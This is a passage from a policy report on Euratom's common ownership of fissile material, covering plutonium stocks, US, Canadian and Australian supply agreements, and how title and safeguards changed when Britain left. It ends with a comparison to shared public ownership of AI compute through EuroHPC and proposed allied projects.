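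IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) confirms that all 99.25 tonnes of plutonium are under Euratom safeguards, so they should be Community property under Article 86. But IPFM lists them as owned by France, following the declarations that governments send to the IAEA.

Other members have very little. Germany reported no separated plutonium on its territory for the fifth year in a row, and probably has less than a tonne abroad. Belgium reported less than 50 kilograms. Italy has 1.58 tonnes, held in Britain. Britain has a larger stock than France but has left Euratom.

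The contrast between France and Germany is good evidence that Euratom does not control the amount of nuclear material it owns. The same treaty and ownership rules apply in both countries, but each set its own energy policy. France kept reprocessing its spent fuel, while Germany banned shipments of spent fuel for reprocessing from 2005.

The treaty gives the Commission two ways to influence how much nuclear material is produced, both outside the ownership chapter. Companies must tell the Commission about major new plants before they sign the first contracts, and it can then give a non-binding opinion. Under Article 80, in the safeguards chapter, it may require holders to deposit surplus plutonium with the Supply Agency or in stores it can supervise, but it must return the plutonium as soon as the holder asks to use it. There is no sign that the Commission has used either power to limit production.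 It also has no financial reason to, because the holder pays for storage and bears any fall in value.

### A rationing system without a shortage

The supply chapter's formula for sharing out scarce fuel has no effect when producers offer at least as much as users order, as they did from about 1960. The American hold on Congolese uranium ended, prospectors found new deposits, and Washington made it easier to trade nuclear materials. Demand was also weaker than expected. Europe had too much coal by 1959, and then plenty of cheap oil, so utilities had less reason to order nuclear power stations. Armand and his colleagues had set a target of 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1967, two and a half times what the six countries were planning separately, and Europe fell far short of it.

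In May 1957, less than two months after the six signed the treaty, Armand and colleagues wrote that fuel for their target would be "obtained without difficulty". They still expected ownership to have a practical use. Euratom would keep title to the enriched uranium it supplied and might centrally finance fuel, which they expected to cost about $2,000 million in total over ten years. In practice, utilities bought their own fuel. Enriched uranium was not scarce either. In 1958 Congress let the American government transfer up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to Euratom. By the time of a congressional hearing in the early 1970s, the limit had risen to 215,000 kilograms, with a proposal to add another 368,000.

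The glut makes it hard to judge how far the supply rules could limit civil programmes, because rationing only holds buyers back when supply is short. The Agency's later restrictions on Russian uranium affected where utilities bought their fuel and what they paid, but utilities could still get enough.

### Did common rules help fuel to move?

Defenders of the system can argue that it helped civil programmes to grow. The treaty abolished customs duties and quotas on nuclear goods between members, and the same inspectors tracked the material as it moved between countries. A Belgian utility could have its uranium enriched in France, send the spent fuel back there for reprocessing and use the plutonium in new fuel at home. Without common rules, each step might have required a separate agreement between governments.

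This mattered most to small countries. Armand and his colleagues pointed out that plants that make or reprocess fuel need orders from many reactors to be economic. A country acting alone might have waited years before it could justify building one. Under Euratom, a country with a few reactors could use its neighbours' plants, and if a neighbour blocked the fuel, it could go to the Court of Justice.

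Belgium and Iran had similar shares in Eurodif, but only Belgium had that legal protection. Iran had also cancelled its orders and come under Western sanctions, so their different treatment is weak evidence about Euratom's effect. Spain bought its share in Eurodif long before it joined the Community in 1986, and Switzerland built nuclear power stations without ever joining. Membership probably made the fuel trade easier, but countries could take part without it.

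The benefits also came mainly from free trade and shared inspection. Common ownership may have simplified matters a little, since fuel did not change owner when it crossed borders between member states. But the Community has never owned reactor parts or centrifuges, and they also cross those borders duty-free.

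## What did Europe gain by dealing with the United States as one party?

Until the end of 1995, European companies could reprocess American uranium fuel without the US government's permission, and no American inspectors checked what happened to the plutonium. Most other customers of the United States had stricter terms. Euratom obtained its more lenient terms in 1958 by signing one agreement for all six members, and it kept them for seventeen years after Congress called for their replacement. The current agreement gives the United States more formal rights, but the Europeans still seldom have to ask permission.

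### Why a supplier prefers one partner

A government that exports uranium wants to know where the uranium will go after the first customer. Uranium sold to a German utility might be made into fuel rods in Belgium, used in Germany and reprocessed in France. With a separate agreement for each country, the exporter would need promises from all three and might have to approve every border crossing. Fuel can move between 15 pairs of countries in a group of six, and between 351 pairs in a group of 27. With one agreement for the whole group, the exporter only has to worry about fuel leaving the group.

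The United States could have dealt with the Europeans separately. According to Skogmar, its Atomic Energy Commission was negotiating agreements with several countries in 1955, including France and West Germany. The Euratom treaty required the Community to take over its members' existing agreements as far as possible, and let the Euratom Commission object to new ones. Mathijsen, the Euratom legal adviser, expected these rules to make the Community the only channel for nuclear dealings with outsiders, and thought the members would negotiate better together.

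A supplier gains from dealing with a group of states as one party only if the group can make its members keep their promises. The Community can do this through its binding rules, its inspectors and the Supply Agency's power to refuse contracts.

Common ownership suited the Americans in 1958 because it let their government sell fuel to another public owner instead of to dozens of companies. It also gave the Community a possible claim to any fuel that a company sent abroad without permission. But the Community's power to make promises to suppliers comes from the treaty's chapter on external relations and does not depend on ownership.

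### The programme of 1958

President Eisenhower signed the Euratom Cooperation Act on 28 August 1958, and the United States and Euratom concluded their main agreement on 8 November. They planned to build power stations in the Community with a total capacity of about a million kilowatts by the end of 1963, using reactor types developed in the United States. Two of the reactors could start as much as two years later.

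The Act made the programme attractive by letting the American government sell or lease the Community 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offer up to $90 million in guarantees against high fuel costs. It also provided an initial $3 million for joint research, which the Community had to match. The Americans could buy up to 4,100 kilograms of the reactors' plutonium, for peaceful use only. This offer gave utilities some income and could have removed enough plutonium from Europe for about 500 bombs, by the IAEA's planning figure.

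The research programme was popular, with more than 400 proposals soon after the agreement was signed, but the power station programme was not. By 1961 Mathijsen expected only one reactor to be running by the end of 1963 instead of five, and perhaps two more by the end of 1965. He blamed the end of the fuel shortage and the unattractive conditions attached to the programme. Utilities eventually built three stations, at Garigliano in Italy, Gundremmingen in Bavaria and Chooz in northern France. Their combined capacity fell well short of a million kilowatts.

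The agreement's rules on inspection lasted longer. As an exception to its usual policy, the United States agreed that the material and equipment it supplied would be under Euratom's control alone. Britain and Canada made the same concession in 1959. Euratom had no inspection record when the United States agreed to this in November 1958. Its inspection system only began to operate in June 1959, and the first inspectors visited plants early in 1960. A better explanation is that the Americans wanted Western Europe to unite, a wish that had shaped their policy throughout the treaty talks.

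The agreement also gave the United States few rights over the fuel after delivery. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, the Europeans had to keep the fuel out of weapons and other military uses and apply Euratom safeguards. They needed American consent only to send it outside the Community. Most other American agreements also required consent for reprocessing.

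### How the IAEA came in

Euratom's inspectors soon had to share their role with the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. The Euratom members among them did not want two complete inspection systems in every plant, but other governments were reluctant to let a group of allies inspect one another without outside checks.

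Euratom, the IAEA and seven member states (Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) settled this in an agreement signed on 5 April 1973. Euratom kept its own accounts and inspections, and passed the accounts to the IAEA. The IAEA uses Euratom's work, but must be able to verify it independently and send its own inspectors. The agreement came into force on 21 February 1977. France and Britain, which had nuclear weapons, made separate agreements with both organisations.

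The states and the Community all signed the 1973 agreement, so neither the states nor the Community could avoid their duties because the other owned the material. This addressed the American worry in 1967 that material owned by Euratom might escape safeguards. It also meant that the rest of the world no longer accepted a single inspectorate, as the Americans had in 1958.

### Congress demands consent rights

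In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which tightened the conditions on American nuclear exports. Customers without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil material. Euratom's members already met this condition under the 1973 agreement. But the Act also required American consent before anyone reprocessed American fuel, and the 1958 agreement gave the United States no such right. Congress therefore called for a new agreement with Euratom.

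The Europeans saw this as interference in their energy policies. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996), a review of the deal that eventually followed, reports that delays in approving other countries' requests confirmed their fears. They could expect similar treatment to Japan's. In August 1978, Japan had to ask for permission to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and it kept making such requests for ten years, according to Kerr and Nikitin's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), a guide for members of Congress.

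The Act let the president waive its new conditions for existing agreements, one year at a time. Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton all did so for Euratom. The waivers were meant to give the two sides time to negotiate, but they also removed most of the pressure on the Europeans, who kept their fuel and their old terms. The member governments did not adopt the instructions for negotiating a replacement until 16 December 1991, according to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement*.

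By then both sides had a deadline, because the old agreement was due to expire on 31 December 1995. A waiver could suspend the Act's conditions but could not extend an expired agreement. After that date, American companies would not be allowed to export reactor fuel to any member state, and Japan would have to stop sending American-origin spent fuel to the Community. The American enrichment company estimated that it would lose contracts worth $160 million and another $470 million would be at risk. It might also miss out on $1.8 billion of new business with Europe and Japan.

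The two sides signed a new agreement in November 1995, but Congress still had 90 days to review it. American exports stopped at the end of the year and could not resume until the agreement came into force on 12 April 1996. This interruption of more than three months affected all fifteen members at once, which is a drawback of having only one agreement.

### What each side conceded in 1995

The Europeans accepted that American approval was necessary, and the Americans gave most of it in advance. The agreement says that activities "may be carried out" if they meet its conditions. It avoids the words "consent" and "approval", but GAO concluded that its wording was enough to satisfy the Act.

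| Activity | What American law requires | What the 1995 agreement allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | Approval beforehand | Reprocessing at four listed plants, two in France and two in Britain. The Community can add others after notifying Washington and receiving an acknowledgement |
| Storing separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Approval of the store beforehand | Storage at any site on a confidential list that meets international standards of protection |
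| Sending material outside the Community | Consent beforehand | Transfers of low-enriched uranium to countries on an agreed list. Plutonium and spent fuel generally need separate approval, with an exception for Japan |
| Moving material between member states | Nothing, because the Community counts as one party | Free movement |

The biggest gain for the United States was the right to suspend approval for reprocessing, which it did not have under the old agreement. The president must personally decide to suspend approval after consulting the Community, and must have objective evidence of a serious threat to American security or a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. The suspension must be as short as possible, and the United States may not use it merely because it dislikes European energy policy. GAO found it "difficult to envision" events serious enough to justify a suspension.

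The United States can also demand the return of what it supplied in certain cases, for example if the other side ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It must first consult the Community, and must pay the fair market value of the material and the cost of moving it. The United States does not own the fuel, but its right is much like the one the Community has as owner. Under Article 89, the Community must credit a holder with the current value of any material it takes back.

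Washington still had little idea where its uranium was. In 1996 it was negotiating for an annual report on the amount of American-origin material in the Community, but the report would not show how much was in each country or plant. The year before, GAO had found trade statistics showing American plutonium going to Denmark, Greece and Portugal, none of which had a nuclear power programme. American licensing officials doubted the figures but could not completely rule them out, because companies could move the plutonium between member states without telling the United States.

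The Europeans kept most of what mattered to them, partly because the United States had already given long-term consent to other countries. It first did so in agreements with Sweden, Norway and Finland in 1984 and 1985, for reprocessing in Britain and France, and it gave Japan much broader consent in 1988. GAO advised at the time that the Japanese agreement did not satisfy the Act, but the Senate rejected a motion to block it by 53 votes to 30. After that, the United States would have found it hard to refuse the Community similar terms.

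### After the first thirty years

The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026. It then renews for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice before a term ends. There is no sign that either side gave notice by October 2025, the deadline for ending it in 2026, so the agreement should be in force until April 2031.

American government sources are consistent with this. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* describes "rolling 5-year extensions" after April 2026, and Kerr and Nikitin still listed the agreement in September 2026, with automatic renewals. The official record of Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) gives an end date of 11 April 2026, which seems to be only the end of the first term.

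Five years is short for an industry whose supply contracts can last ten. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, noted that several agreements with European allies would soon lapse or move to shorter extensions. President Trump had already told the State Department to "aggressively renegotiate" those due to expire within a decade. Congress has since required the secretary of state to try to renew or renegotiate agreements that expire within ten years of 18 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, a summary of American law. The Euratom agreement probably qualifies, because its present term ends in 2031, but no replacement has appeared.

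Even if one side ended the agreement, the fuel already in Europe would still be subject to conditions, because American law requires safeguards on exported material to continue indefinitely.

### Canada, Australia and uranium with conditions

Canada, now the largest supplier of natural uranium to EU utilities, was less patient than the United States. It stopped shipments to the Community at the beginning of 1977 while it negotiated stricter terms. The result was an exchange of letters dated 16 January 1978, recorded in Euratom's *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978). For Canadian uranium delivered since 20 December 1974, the Community had to give notice before reprocessing it or enriching it beyond 20 per cent, and then consult Canada if asked. But the letters allowed both activities in existing and planned plants "if the need arises". For the time being, Canada also limited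 exports roughly to the Community's current needs.

Canada signed one agreement with Euratom but still distinguished between its members. France had not yet completed its agreement with the IAEA, so Canadian uranium could go there for enrichment or reprocessing but had to leave afterwards. Britain's agreement was not in force either, and Canada gave Britain a grace period of up to eighteen months.

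Australia reached an agreement with Euratom in 1981 and replaced it with a new one in 2012. Like the later American agreement, it approved reprocessing in advance for an agreed programme, so companies did not have to ask each time. All three suppliers thus ended up controlling reprocessing mainly through general conditions.

These conditions, known as obligations, stay with the material when it changes hands. If a German utility buys natural uranium from Canada and has it enriched in the United States, the Community owns the fuel that arrives in Germany, but the fuel carries both Canadian and American obligations. The Community also owns the plutonium that forms in the fuel, and that plutonium carries both sets of obligations because the agreements cover material produced from the suppliers' exports.

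Most reactors contain uranium from several countries, and nobody can tell which atom of plutonium came from which supplier. The usual solution is to divide it in proportion:

plutonium with Canadian obligations = total plutonium × (fuel with Canadian obligations / total fuel)

If 30 of the 80 tonnes of fuel in a reactor have Canadian obligations, and the reactor makes 200 kilograms of plutonium, then 75 kilograms of the plutonium have them too. Operators record the obligations in their accounts, and the Commission has to check that everyone respects them.

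Obligations can restrict a state more than the Community's title does. The Euratom treaty allows a French government to take civil plutonium out of Community ownership by assigning it to defence, but the Canadian obligations would require the 75 kilograms in this example to stay in civil use for as long as the material exists. They would not fully prevent weapons use, because they apply to a quantity of plutonium and France could use other plutonium for its warheads. Canada obtained these obligations by refusing to sell without them.

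### Where did the bargaining power come from?

The Community's ownership of fissile material probably added little to what Europe gained by dealing with the United States as one party. Canada and Australia mainly sell natural uranium, which the Community does not own, but Euratom could still give them undertakings about it. Under American law, too, whether material leaves a partner's "jurisdiction or control" matters more than who owns it. Japan has long-term American consent to reprocess its fuel, although no international body owns that fuel, and Britain has had its own agreement with the United States since leaving Euratom. Community ownership may have helped in 1958, but the United States ended compulsory public ownership at home in 1964.

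Common inspection was more important, because without it the Americans would have wanted to send their own inspectors or keep tighter control of the fuel. Common inspection explains why they were willing to make one agreement, but not why the terms were so generous, since Japan's material was also under IAEA inspection and Japan still had to ask for permission until 1988.

A comparison with Japan also rules out the simplest market-size argument, that the United States made concessions to Europe because Europe was its best customer.

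| | Euratom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| American uranium and plutonium exports, 1989 to August 1994 | $1.1 billion | $4 billion |
| American enrichment services, fiscal years 1989 to 1993 | $168 million | $1.6 billion |
| Permission to reprocess after the 1978 Act | Not needed under the old agreement | Needed case by case until 1988 |

Japan spent almost ten times as much as the Community on American enrichment. But the Community had its own enrichment plants, run by Urenco and Eurodif, and could replace American fuel more easily. It also had the reprocessing plants that Japan used. From 1980 to 1994, Japan sent them American-origin material containing about 37 tonnes of plutonium. If the United States had cut off the Community, this trade would have stopped too, and American companies expected that their Japanese customers would then look for other suppliers.

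The Community's strongest assets were therefore its ability to do without the Americans and an old agreement that it was in no hurry to replace. Dealing as one party extended these advantages to members that did not have them individually. France had uranium mines, enrichment and reprocessing and could presumably have held out alone, but Belgium or Ireland could not. Sweden and Finland, which were outside Euratom in the mid-1980s, accepted American consent rights in return for long-term approval about ten years before the Community did. If each member had had its own agreement, Washington could have started with those that most needed its fuel and used their terms as a precedent for the rest.

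## What happened to the Community's title when Britain left?

The Community's title went to whoever already held the material. At 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, the Community stopped owning the enriched uranium and plutonium in Britain, including well over 100 tonnes of separated plutonium. Nobody paid for the material, and none of it had to move. Britain took almost four years to replace the inspectors and trade agreements it had relied on as a member.

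Britain gave notice to the EU and Euratom together in March 2017, for reasons unrelated to the ownership of nuclear material. *United Kingdom discusses implications of its departure from Euratom treaty* (Lowry, 2017) quotes a minister's explanation that their common institutions made the two "uniquely legally joined". The nuclear industry's trade association wanted to stay in Euratom, but according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, that would have meant accepting the Court of Justice and free movement for nuclear specialists, both of which Theresa May's government had ruled out.

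### Who owns the material now?

In July 2017, Britain said it wanted title to pass to everyone with the right to use and consume the material, wherever they were based, as World Nuclear News' *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom* reports. It mostly got this in Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020). Britain formally left on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules applied there until the end of the year. Special fissile materials in Britain then became the property of their holders, who also kept the right to use and consume them. The Community kept some powers over material whose holders were in the remaining member states.

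| Material at the end of 2020 | Owner before | Owner after |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium or plutonium in Britain, British holder | The Community | The holder |
| The same in Britain, holder in a member state | The Community | The holder, but the Community keeps an owner's powers |
| Japanese plutonium sent to Britain for reprocessing | Its Japanese owners | No change |
| Natural and depleted uranium in Britain | Whoever owned it under national law | No change |
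| Enriched uranium in France, British holder | The Community | The Community |

The third row rests on the assumption that the treaty's exemption for foreign material sent in for processing covered the Japanese plutonium. The last row shows that title depended on where the material was, not on the nationality of the company using it. A British company could own fuel stored in Britain but not identical fuel stored in France.

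Plutonium was the most sensitive of these materials. At the end of 2024 Britain had 140.9 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, according to the *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator. That is enough for about 17,600 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. Stores at reprocessing plants held 137.5 tonnes, almost all of it at Sellafield. Foreign customers owned 24.1 tonnes, of which IPFM attributes 21.7 tonnes to Japan and 1.58 tonnes to Italy. The remaining 116.8 tonnes was British-owned. These figures are from four years after the title passed, but the stock had probably not changed much.

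Some of the British-owned plutonium had changed hands before. In July 2014 the government announced that its Nuclear Decommissioning Authority would take ownership of about 800 kilograms from a Swedish utility and about 140 kilograms from a German research organisation. *UK decision to take over foreign plutonium raises safeguards questions* (Lowry and Schneider, 2014) describes this as taking "title". Under Euratom law, though, the Community presumably had title both before and after the deal, and the parties traded the right to use the plutonium, along with the cost of looking after it.

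### The powers the Community kept

Where the holder is in a member state, the withdrawal agreement gives the Community most of what it had as owner:

- It can require the holder to deposit the material with the Supply Agency or in a store the Commission can supervise.
- It can conclude contracts to supply the material to anyone in Britain or another outside country.
- It can exercise any other rights that ownership would have given it under the Euratom treaty.

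One of the Community's safeguards rules also still applies to this material, and the holder needs its own government's authorisation to export it to an outside country. According to the agreement, these powers protect the common supply policy and the nuclear common market.

An Italian holder now has title to its plutonium in Britain, which it could not have in Italy, but the Community can still exercise an owner's rights over the plutonium. If the plutonium went back to Italy, the Community would presumably own it again as soon as it crossed the border.

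This is the best evidence that Brussels attached some value to ownership, at least for material outside the Community, where Mathijsen had expected it to matter. But the negotiators ended the old title rather than relying on it, and wrote the powers they wanted into a new treaty, which Britain signed. There is no sign that the Community has used those powers.

### A "tidying-up exercise"

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Special Fissile Materials (Right of Use and Consumption)* (2018) explained to British industry what it was gaining. It described Euratom's ownership as a "sovereign right" to ultimately dispose of the material, which ranked above ordinary commercial and property rights. The memorandum accompanied regulations that removed the treaty right to use and consume the material, along with the conditions attached to that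 right. Without the regulations, Parliament's decision to keep much of European law in force after Brexit would have preserved both. British companies would then have owned their fuel but been free to use it only if they obeyed Euratom rules that no longer applied in Britain.

The department called this "purely a legislative tidying-up exercise". It counted about 100 holders in Britain, including some small research laboratories, and assumed that someone at each would spend between fifteen minutes and an hour reading the regulations. It put the total cost at £410 to £3,430, or roughly £4 to £34 per holder, and expected no other effect on business. Britain revoked the regulations on 1 March 2024, according to a note to the *Special Fissile Materials (Right of Use and Consumption) (EU Exit) Regulations* (2018).

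### What Britain had to rebuild

Inspection and trade took far more work. Britain had to replace a set of arrangements that it had previously shared with the other members.

| What Britain needed | What it replaced | When |
|---|---|---|
| A national safeguards system | Euratom's accounts and inspectors | Work began in 2017, ONR took over on 1 January 2021 |
| Agreement with the United States | The Euratom agreement of 1995 | Signed 4 May 2018 |
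| Two agreements with the IAEA | A three-way agreement that included Euratom | Signed 7 June 2018 |
| Agreement with Australia | Euratom's agreement | Signed 21 August 2018 |
| Agreement with Canada | Euratom's agreement | Signed 2 November 2018 |
| Agreement with Euratom | Membership | Agreed in December 2020 |

Britain already had its own 1998 agreement with Japan, but had to adapt it to the new safeguards. The UK government's notice to industry, *Civil nuclear regulation if there's no Brexit deal* (2019), lists the dates of the three supplier agreements.

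Britain signed its supplier agreements quickly, the last of them about nineteen months after it gave notice. It was an established customer, and all three suppliers wanted trade to continue. The American and British governments said in their agreement that they wished to continue the cooperation they had under the Euratom agreement (UK government (2018)). A country that had a new nuclear industry, or that its suppliers distrusted, might have waited much longer.

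The safeguards system took longer because ONR had to hire and train people. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019), by February 2019, six weeks before Britain was then due to leave, ONR had four nuclear material accountants and 16 safeguards officers still training to be inspectors. In January it had started processing companies' reports alongside Euratom, using a new computer system, with a manual procedure ready in case the system failed. The government aimed to meet international standards by March 2019 but to match Euratom's only by the end of 2020. Brexit was then delayed and followed by a transition period, which gave ONR time it needed.

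The estimated cost rose from £10 million to £28 million, which worried members of parliament. The department explained that the higher figure also included the cost of running the system from April 2019 to December 2020. Even £10 million is nearly 3,000 times the highest estimate of what the change of title would cost business. The comparison is loose, because one figure is public spending and the other is staff time in companies, but it suggests that the system took much more work than the change of title.

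Article 81 of the withdrawal agreement requires Britain to apply safeguards as effective and as wide in coverage as Euratom's. Lowry argued in 2017 that no national regulator could adequately replace Euratom. As a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, Britain does not have to put its civil plants under IAEA safeguards, so without Euratom it would in effect police itself. He thought Britain should pay for the IAEA to inspect the plants that Euratom had covered.

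The figures for 2024 suggest he had a point. IPFM counts 232 tonnes of declared civil plutonium worldwide as outside international safeguards. The American (49.4 tonnes), Russian (66.1) and British-owned (116.8) stocks add up to 232.3 tonnes, so IPFM apparently includes all of Britain's own plutonium. Euratom inspected that plutonium until Britain left. ONR may inspect it just as carefully, but it answers to the same state that owns most of the material. For other countries, this switch to a national inspector is probably the most important change, and it would have been the same if the Community had never owned any of the plutonium.

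### The signature worried companies more than the title

Utilities and fuel companies were more concerned about their contracts. Many had agreements to deliver fuel between Britain and the rest of the Community for years after Brexit, and the Supply Agency had signed these on the basis that both parties were inside the Community. According to the UK government's *Technical note* on supply contracts, several operators, including some in the remaining member states, asked the British government whether the signatures would still count. Britain proposed that the contracts remain valid without further approval. The EU thought that those between British and EU companies needed to be approved again.

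In the political declaration that accompanied the withdrawal agreement, the EU said only that the Agency intended to reassess the contracts "in a timely manner". The Agency then reviewed every supply contract it had signed that involved Britain, and re-signed them all before Britain left. The Commission did the same for contracts that had needed its authorisation, according to its notice to companies, available in Czech as *Vystoupení Spojeného království z EU a acquis Euratomu* (2020).

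No company seems to have lost a contract, but this caused uncertainty for about three years, because a contract without the Agency's signature is void. By contrast, the British government told holders they didn't need to do anything about the title.

Trade across the Channel also became more complicated. A company now needs the Commission's authorisation, as well as the Agency's signature, to export Community-made nuclear material to Britain. Fuel of American or Canadian origin may also require a special procedure or the supplier's prior consent. Britain's agreement with Euratom, separate from the wider trade deal, provides a framework for this trade but does not restore the common market.

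### Did anyone bargain over the title?

In July 2017 the press reported an apparent British threat to send foreign radioactive material back to the EU if the talks failed. India Environment Portal's *UK threatens to return radioactive waste to EU without nuclear deal* reported one EU diplomat's joke that they would have "the coastguard ready". Verdict, a business news site, wrote that almost a fifth of a British stockpile of 126 tonnes came from EU countries such as Germany, Italy and Sweden. That share was far too high if the stockpile was plutonium, because nearly all the foreign plutonium in Britain is Japanese. On the 2024 figures, at most about 2.4 tonnes could belong to owners in the EU.

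The business department replied that the talks were about "legal ownership not physical location", and that the owners and Britain would settle the material's future on commercial terms. If it was a threat, it had little to do with Community ownership, because Britain physically held the material and could have made the same threat if its foreign customers had held full title all along.

The nuclear articles do not seem to have been much of an obstacle to the withdrawal agreement. The two sides had agreed all the Euratom articles of the draft by 28 June 2018, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018). The wider agreement took until November, and the British parliament then rejected it three times. The Community kept more power over material held by EU companies than Britain had proposed, so the two sides did negotiate somewhat over ownership, but nothing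 suggests that either gave up anything important for it.

The treatment of inspection equipment helps to explain why. Under Article 84, the Community's safeguards equipment in Britain became British property, and Britain had to pay for it at the value recorded in the EU's accounts for 2020. The Community had bought this equipment with its own money, but it had never paid for the plutonium or uranium. When its title to that material ended, the entries in the Supply Agency's financial account could therefore be removed without either side owing the other anything.

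The Community could not credibly have threatened to keep the title either. According to the UK government, Euratom's ownership would have ended even without a deal. The treaty supports this view, since the title depends on Community safeguards, which were about to stop in Britain. The Community also could not easily have collected more than 100 tonnes of plutonium from guarded British stores.

The Community probably would not have wanted to keep its title to Britain's plutonium, which Britain will have to pay a great deal to dispose of. Britain became the undisputed owner in 2020. On 24 January 2025 the government announced, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy*, that it would immobilise the British-owned plutonium at Sellafield. This means turning it into a stable solid that is very hard to use again, storing it, and eventually burying it deep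 underground. Since 2011 the government had preferred to make it into reactor fuel, but it changed its mind after the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority concluded that immobilisation would put the plutonium "beyond reach" soonest and with the greatest confidence of success. Major construction should begin around the end of the decade, and the whole programme will take several decades.

Other members' withdrawals would probably follow the same pattern. A departing state already has the material in its stores, so title passes to the holders almost automatically, but inspection and trade agreements take years to replace because they depend on trained staff and other governments' consent. However, Britain's exit was a fairly easy test of the Community's title, because Britain left on civil terms, already had nuclear weapons, and took plutonium that hardly anyone wanted. If a member without nuclear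 weapons left to build them, the Community would have much more reason to insist on its title. Even then, it would have to get the material out of that country's stores, and Article 86 would still tie the Community's ownership to safeguards that the departing state was about to end.

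## What is proposed, or already running, for shared ownership of AI compute?

European governments already jointly own supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in Luxembourg. This is the best working example of shared ownership of AI compute, but companies own much larger machines. The EU is also seeking bids for far bigger data centres, in which public bodies would own a small part or nothing. Proposals for the United States and its allies to jointly own frontier compute, the machines that train the most capable models, have not been carried out.

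| Design | Who owns the chips? | Who houses them? | Who uses them? | Who sets the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputer (running) | The Joint Undertaking, sometimes with states or companies | A computing centre in a member state | Researchers, public bodies and companies | The Joint Undertaking's board |
| EU "AI gigafactory" (out to tender) | A consortium, with at most 17% for the Joint Undertaking | A site in a member state | The consortium's customers, the EU and the states that pay | The consortium, subject to some public vetoes |
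| US-led allied project (proposed) | The partners, until they pass the chips on | The United States | Partner states and companies | The US government, after consulting the others |
| "CERN for AI" (proposed) | A research organisation | One or more member states | Mainly researchers | Member states |
| "Intelsat for AI" (proposed) | Members, in weighted shares | Open to negotiation | Members and paying customers | Members, with weighted votes |

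### Who has the chips today?

Companies own most frontier compute, and most of it is in the United States. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of that performance. These shares are rough, because Epoch had probably found only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since.

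In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that almost the only companies that could still afford frontier training were Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, their AI company partners, and the Chinese equivalents of these companies.

Chip production involves more countries, but few companies. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean and Japanese companies fill other roles in the supply chain. European governments that want their own data centres still depend on these companies. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips in the planned European sites will be American.

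### How EuroHPC shares a supercomputer

The Joint Undertaking is a legal person, set up to last until the end of 2033. Its members are the EU, the participating states (some outside the EU) and associations of companies. Its 2021 founding regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets different terms for different machines.

| Machine | Owner | Most the Union pays | Most computing time the Union gets | When ownership can pass on |
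|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | The Joint Undertaking | 50% of buying and running costs | 50% | After five years |
| Quantum computer | The Joint Undertaking | 50% of buying and running costs | 50% | After four years |
| Mid-range supercomputer | The Joint Undertaking and national authorities | 35% of buying and running costs | 35% | Once fully depreciated |
| Industrial supercomputer | The Joint Undertaking, alone or with companies | 35% of the purchase price | 35% | After four years |

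A member state that wants a high-end machine proposes a computing centre, known as the hosting entity, and promises to cover whatever the Union does not pay. Several states can bid together as a hosting consortium. The Joint Undertaking's Governing Board chooses among the bids. A state that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine normally must wait five years before bidding for another, which spreads the machines among states.

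The Joint Undertaking buys and owns the machine, and the hosting entity runs it. Before the purchase, the two sign an agreement covering liability, security, the quality of service and what happens when the machine gets old. EU law governs the agreement, the host country's law applies where EU law doesn't cover a matter, and disputes go to the Court of Justice. The hosting entity must have its costs and users' computing time audited, and report every January on how much time each user has had. The Joint Undertaking is not liable for damage the hosting entity causes in running the machine.

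Computing time follows money rather than title:

Union's share of time = Union's contribution / total cost of ownership

The total cost is the purchase price plus the running costs until the machine is transferred or shut down. Suppose this comes to €500 million and the Union pays €200 million. The Union then gets 40 per cent of the computing time and the host state gets 60 per cent. If several states host the machine, they divide the 60 per cent among themselves. The Joint Undertaking still owns the whole machine. Euratom, by comparison, owns all the enriched uranium in its members' reactors but uses none of it.

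The Governing Board decides who can use the Union's part. Access is free for public bodies, small companies working on their own innovations, and firms doing EU-funded research. Independent experts normally judge the applications. Other commercial users pay market prices and can have at most a fifth of the Union's time, or 8 per cent of the machine's total in this example. The Union can also require immediate access in an emergency, or for work it considers essential to its security and defence.

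The 2021 rules said that use of the machines should "focus on civilian applications". The Council of the European Union dropped those words when it rewrote the article in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), and gave no reason in the preamble. The change may matter little in practice, because the rules already had an exception for defence, but military users no longer have to rely on it.

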